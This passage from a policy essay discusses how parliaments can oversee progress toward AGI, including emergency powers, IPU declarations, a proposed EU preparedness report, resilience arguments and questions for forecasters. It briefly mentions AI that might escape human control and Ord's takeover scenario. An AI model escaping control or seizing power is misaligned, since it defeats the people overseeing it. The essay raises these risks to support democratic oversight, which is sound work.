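The committee would need a right to question the government's own evaluators in private. The Liaison Committee heard the AI Security Institute's warning about human control because Burnham read from a letter the institute had written to him, and another prime minister might have kept the letter to himself. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 provides for a steering committee on AGI within the Department of Defense, so members of Congress will learn what it concludes only if the department reports to them fully. A new committee would need little money, and its main political drawback is that existing committees would lose part of their remits.

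### Emergencies and executive power

In RAND's exercises, players who thought an early AGI would give its owner an advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. Real ministers might want the same, so a parliament should decide beforehand how it will supervise them.

A parliament could pass a short law stating who may declare an AI emergency, what that person may then do, and when the powers end. An emergency order might, for example, allow the government to disconnect a data centre for 14 days, require it to brief a small group of members within 24 hours, and lapse unless parliament votes to extend it. The law would also have to say how members will meet and vote if an attack has disabled their usual systems. Drafting such a law costs almost nothing. The danger is that a government will use the powers for something less serious, and a narrow list of powers limits that risk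 better than a promise to use them carefully.

The law should probably define an emergency by its harm, without requiring proof that AI caused it. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the government was treating a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions as AI-enabled because of its speed and nature, but investigators had not established who was responsible. If the law required certainty about the cause, ministers might have to wait months to use a power meant for the first day of an emergency.

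AI may also strengthen governments when there is no emergency. The University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance* argues that AI concentrates decisions in the executive by helping it run its administration, enforce the law and allocate resources. It describes a further shift of power towards the executive as likely within the next few years unless legislatures and courts get similar tools. The argument is plausible and doesn't require AGI, because software that sorts documents and drafts replies already helps the side with more of it. But buying the same software wouldn't be enough for a parliament if ministers kept the information to themselves. A minister with delegated powers, emergency powers and sole access to the evaluators' findings would be very hard to challenge, even if each of these arrangements seemed reasonable when parliament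 approved it.

### What parliaments have agreed so far

In November 2025, more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries met in Malaysia and adopted the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), which makes 13 recommendations. The IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* highlights the recommendations to assess how ready the country is and write a strategy, set common rules against misinformation and AI-generated imitations in politics, teach the public about AI, review privacy and cybersecurity laws, and investigate bias. All of these are worth doing regardless of when, or whether, AGI arrives.

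They would also leave a parliament poorly prepared for 2030, because none of the five involves testing the most advanced models or planning for a crisis. The declaration does convey some urgency and implies a deadline, but it doesn't give one. According to the Parliament of Tonga, it warns that AI is changing faster than regulators can respond, and the participants wanted parliaments to act while they could still shape the technology.

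The IPU committee that called for independent expertise also asked parliaments to carry out the declaration and to name members and staff to exchange experience with other countries. It noted that more than 60 parliaments had taken "significant action" on AI. Such action includes taking part in public consultations, so the figure is a poor guide to how many parliaments could question a forecast or supervise a developer. The committee acknowledged that many parliaments struggle to keep pace. UNDP's *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) sets out the support that parliaments need.

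The IPU now lists "potential extinction-level events" among the risks on its AI web page, and its issue brief *Democratic control of artificial intelligence* suggests what lawmakers can do about extreme risks. The IPU describes the brief's aims as stronger democratic accountability, international cooperation and public safety.

Its seminar took up an international appeal for "red lines", launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The appeal asks governments to agree on a binding ban on certain AI systems and uses. Such a ban doesn't depend on a date either, but some bans are much easier to enforce than others. Inspectors can check, at least in principle, whether a country has connected AI to its nuclear command system. Enforcing a ban on building AI that might escape human control requires predicting how a system will behave, and experts disagree about those predictions.

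The IPU argues that elected representatives have to be involved because the limit of acceptable risk depends on what a society will tolerate. An evaluator can estimate a 2% chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, but knowing how to run the test doesn't qualify the evaluator to decide whether 2% is too much.

### A preparedness report for Europe

In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele and colleagues recommend that the President of the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report". The model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A lead author with high political standing and technical credibility would run a small team of experts, free to reach its own conclusions, and would deliver the report within about six months. It would answer three questions:

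- How can Europe gain economically from AGI without losing its independence?
- How can its institutions and societies prepare for rapid change?
- How can it help to keep the world stable?

They ask for a report instead of immediate measures because Europe could make an expensive mistake either by investing too early in the wrong things or by failing to secure access to systems it turns out to need. They also think European governments know too little about the most advanced AI. Europe has few leading developers of its own and often relies on others for information. The EU's AI Office is comparatively well staffed but has a narrow remit and a fairly small budget. By their figures, European models are six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones, and Europe has about 5% of the world's computing capacity for AI, compared with roughly 75% in the United States.

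A six-month report would take less than a tenth of the time between the AI Act's proposal and its enforcement. It would be useful even if AGI came late, since Europe would still want to know which AI systems it can safely buy from abroad. But a report gives nobody new powers, and its facts would soon be out of date. Negele and colleagues used nothing published after November 2025, so their estimate of when AGI could arrive does not reflect events in 2026. A preparedness report would need regular updates to avoid the same problem.

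The plan also focuses mainly on governments. The lead author would present the report to the European Council, where the heads of government meet. The European Parliament could hold its own hearings on the report, and national parliaments could ask which of the actions fall to them, because defence and intelligence remain largely national matters. Members should also ask where the experts disagree. A single eminent author might smooth over these disagreements, but legislators need to see them to choose between measures.

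### Resilience to the systems that already exist

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from shocks that nobody predicted. A parliament can justify this kind of preparation without estimating when AGI will arrive. For example, a hospital that can work on paper for three days is safer in a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign state or an AI system.

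They are also wary of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If a country's safety depends on three companies controlling their models perfectly, one theft or mistake defeats the whole policy. Many separate defences fail less easily. The rise in reported AI-assisted cyberattacks somewhat supports their view, because these attacks are already a problem for public bodies, and better security for unreleased models would do little about the models attackers already have.

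People who expect AGI soon can accept almost all of this and still think it insufficient. Resilience works well when the damage is limited and people can learn from it, but a country can't recover if a disaster leaves nobody able to organise the recovery. Paper records won't stop a pandemic, and they would not help much against the kind of system Ord has in mind, which could take over the world if its goals were wrong.

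A parliament with limited time has less disagreement to settle than it might seem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept measures that impose little burden more readily than restrictions on development. Such measures include incident reports, an assessment office, a standing committee and better cyber defence, and someone who expects AGI by 2030 would want them too. The dispute is over bans and over duties to stop or delay a model after a bad test result. Supporters of those measures have to show that society could not absorb the danger, and opponents have to explain what would happen if it could not.

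### Questions for a witness who gives a date

Witnesses will keep giving dates, and politicians will keep repeating them. Negele and colleagues quote a 2025 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She said that "we" now expected this the following year, in 2026. A change of more than twenty years would matter a great deal for a seven-year budget, but a listener couldn't tell what counts as approaching human reasoning, who "we" were, or how sure they were.

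A member could learn most of what is missing from a few questions:

- What exactly will have happened on that date, and how would we check? "Approach" could describe a system that does half of what people can do or nearly all of it. The witness should also say whether the system will exist in a laboratory or be in general use.
- What is the chance that it will have happened by 2030, and by 2045? A witness who refuses to give numbers can still say whether either chance is above one half.
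- Is that your own estimate? If it comes from a survey or a forecasting site, the member can ask for the wording of the question and the date of the answers. If the witness says "most experts", the member can ask which ones.
- Does the estimate assume that investment continues and that no government or company slows development? If it does, what would the figure be without those assumptions?
- What did you expect two years ago, and what changed your mind? New measurements are a better reason for moving a date than a new definition of AGI, and a witness who has never moved a date should be able to explain why two years of evidence made no difference.
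- What should we see within the next twelve months if you are right, and what result would make you move your date later? The committee can write down the answer and invite the witness back.
- Have people outside your organisation seen the evidence, and do you or your employer gain if we believe you? An interest doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it makes independent confirmation more valuable.
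- Which measure do you want from us, how long would it take to prepare, and would you still want it if your date were wrong by ten years?

If there is time for only one question, the last is probably the best choice, because the answer shows whether the committee needs to argue about the date. If a witness wants a measure only because they expect AGI by 2030, members can spend the rest of the hearing on the evidence for 2030.
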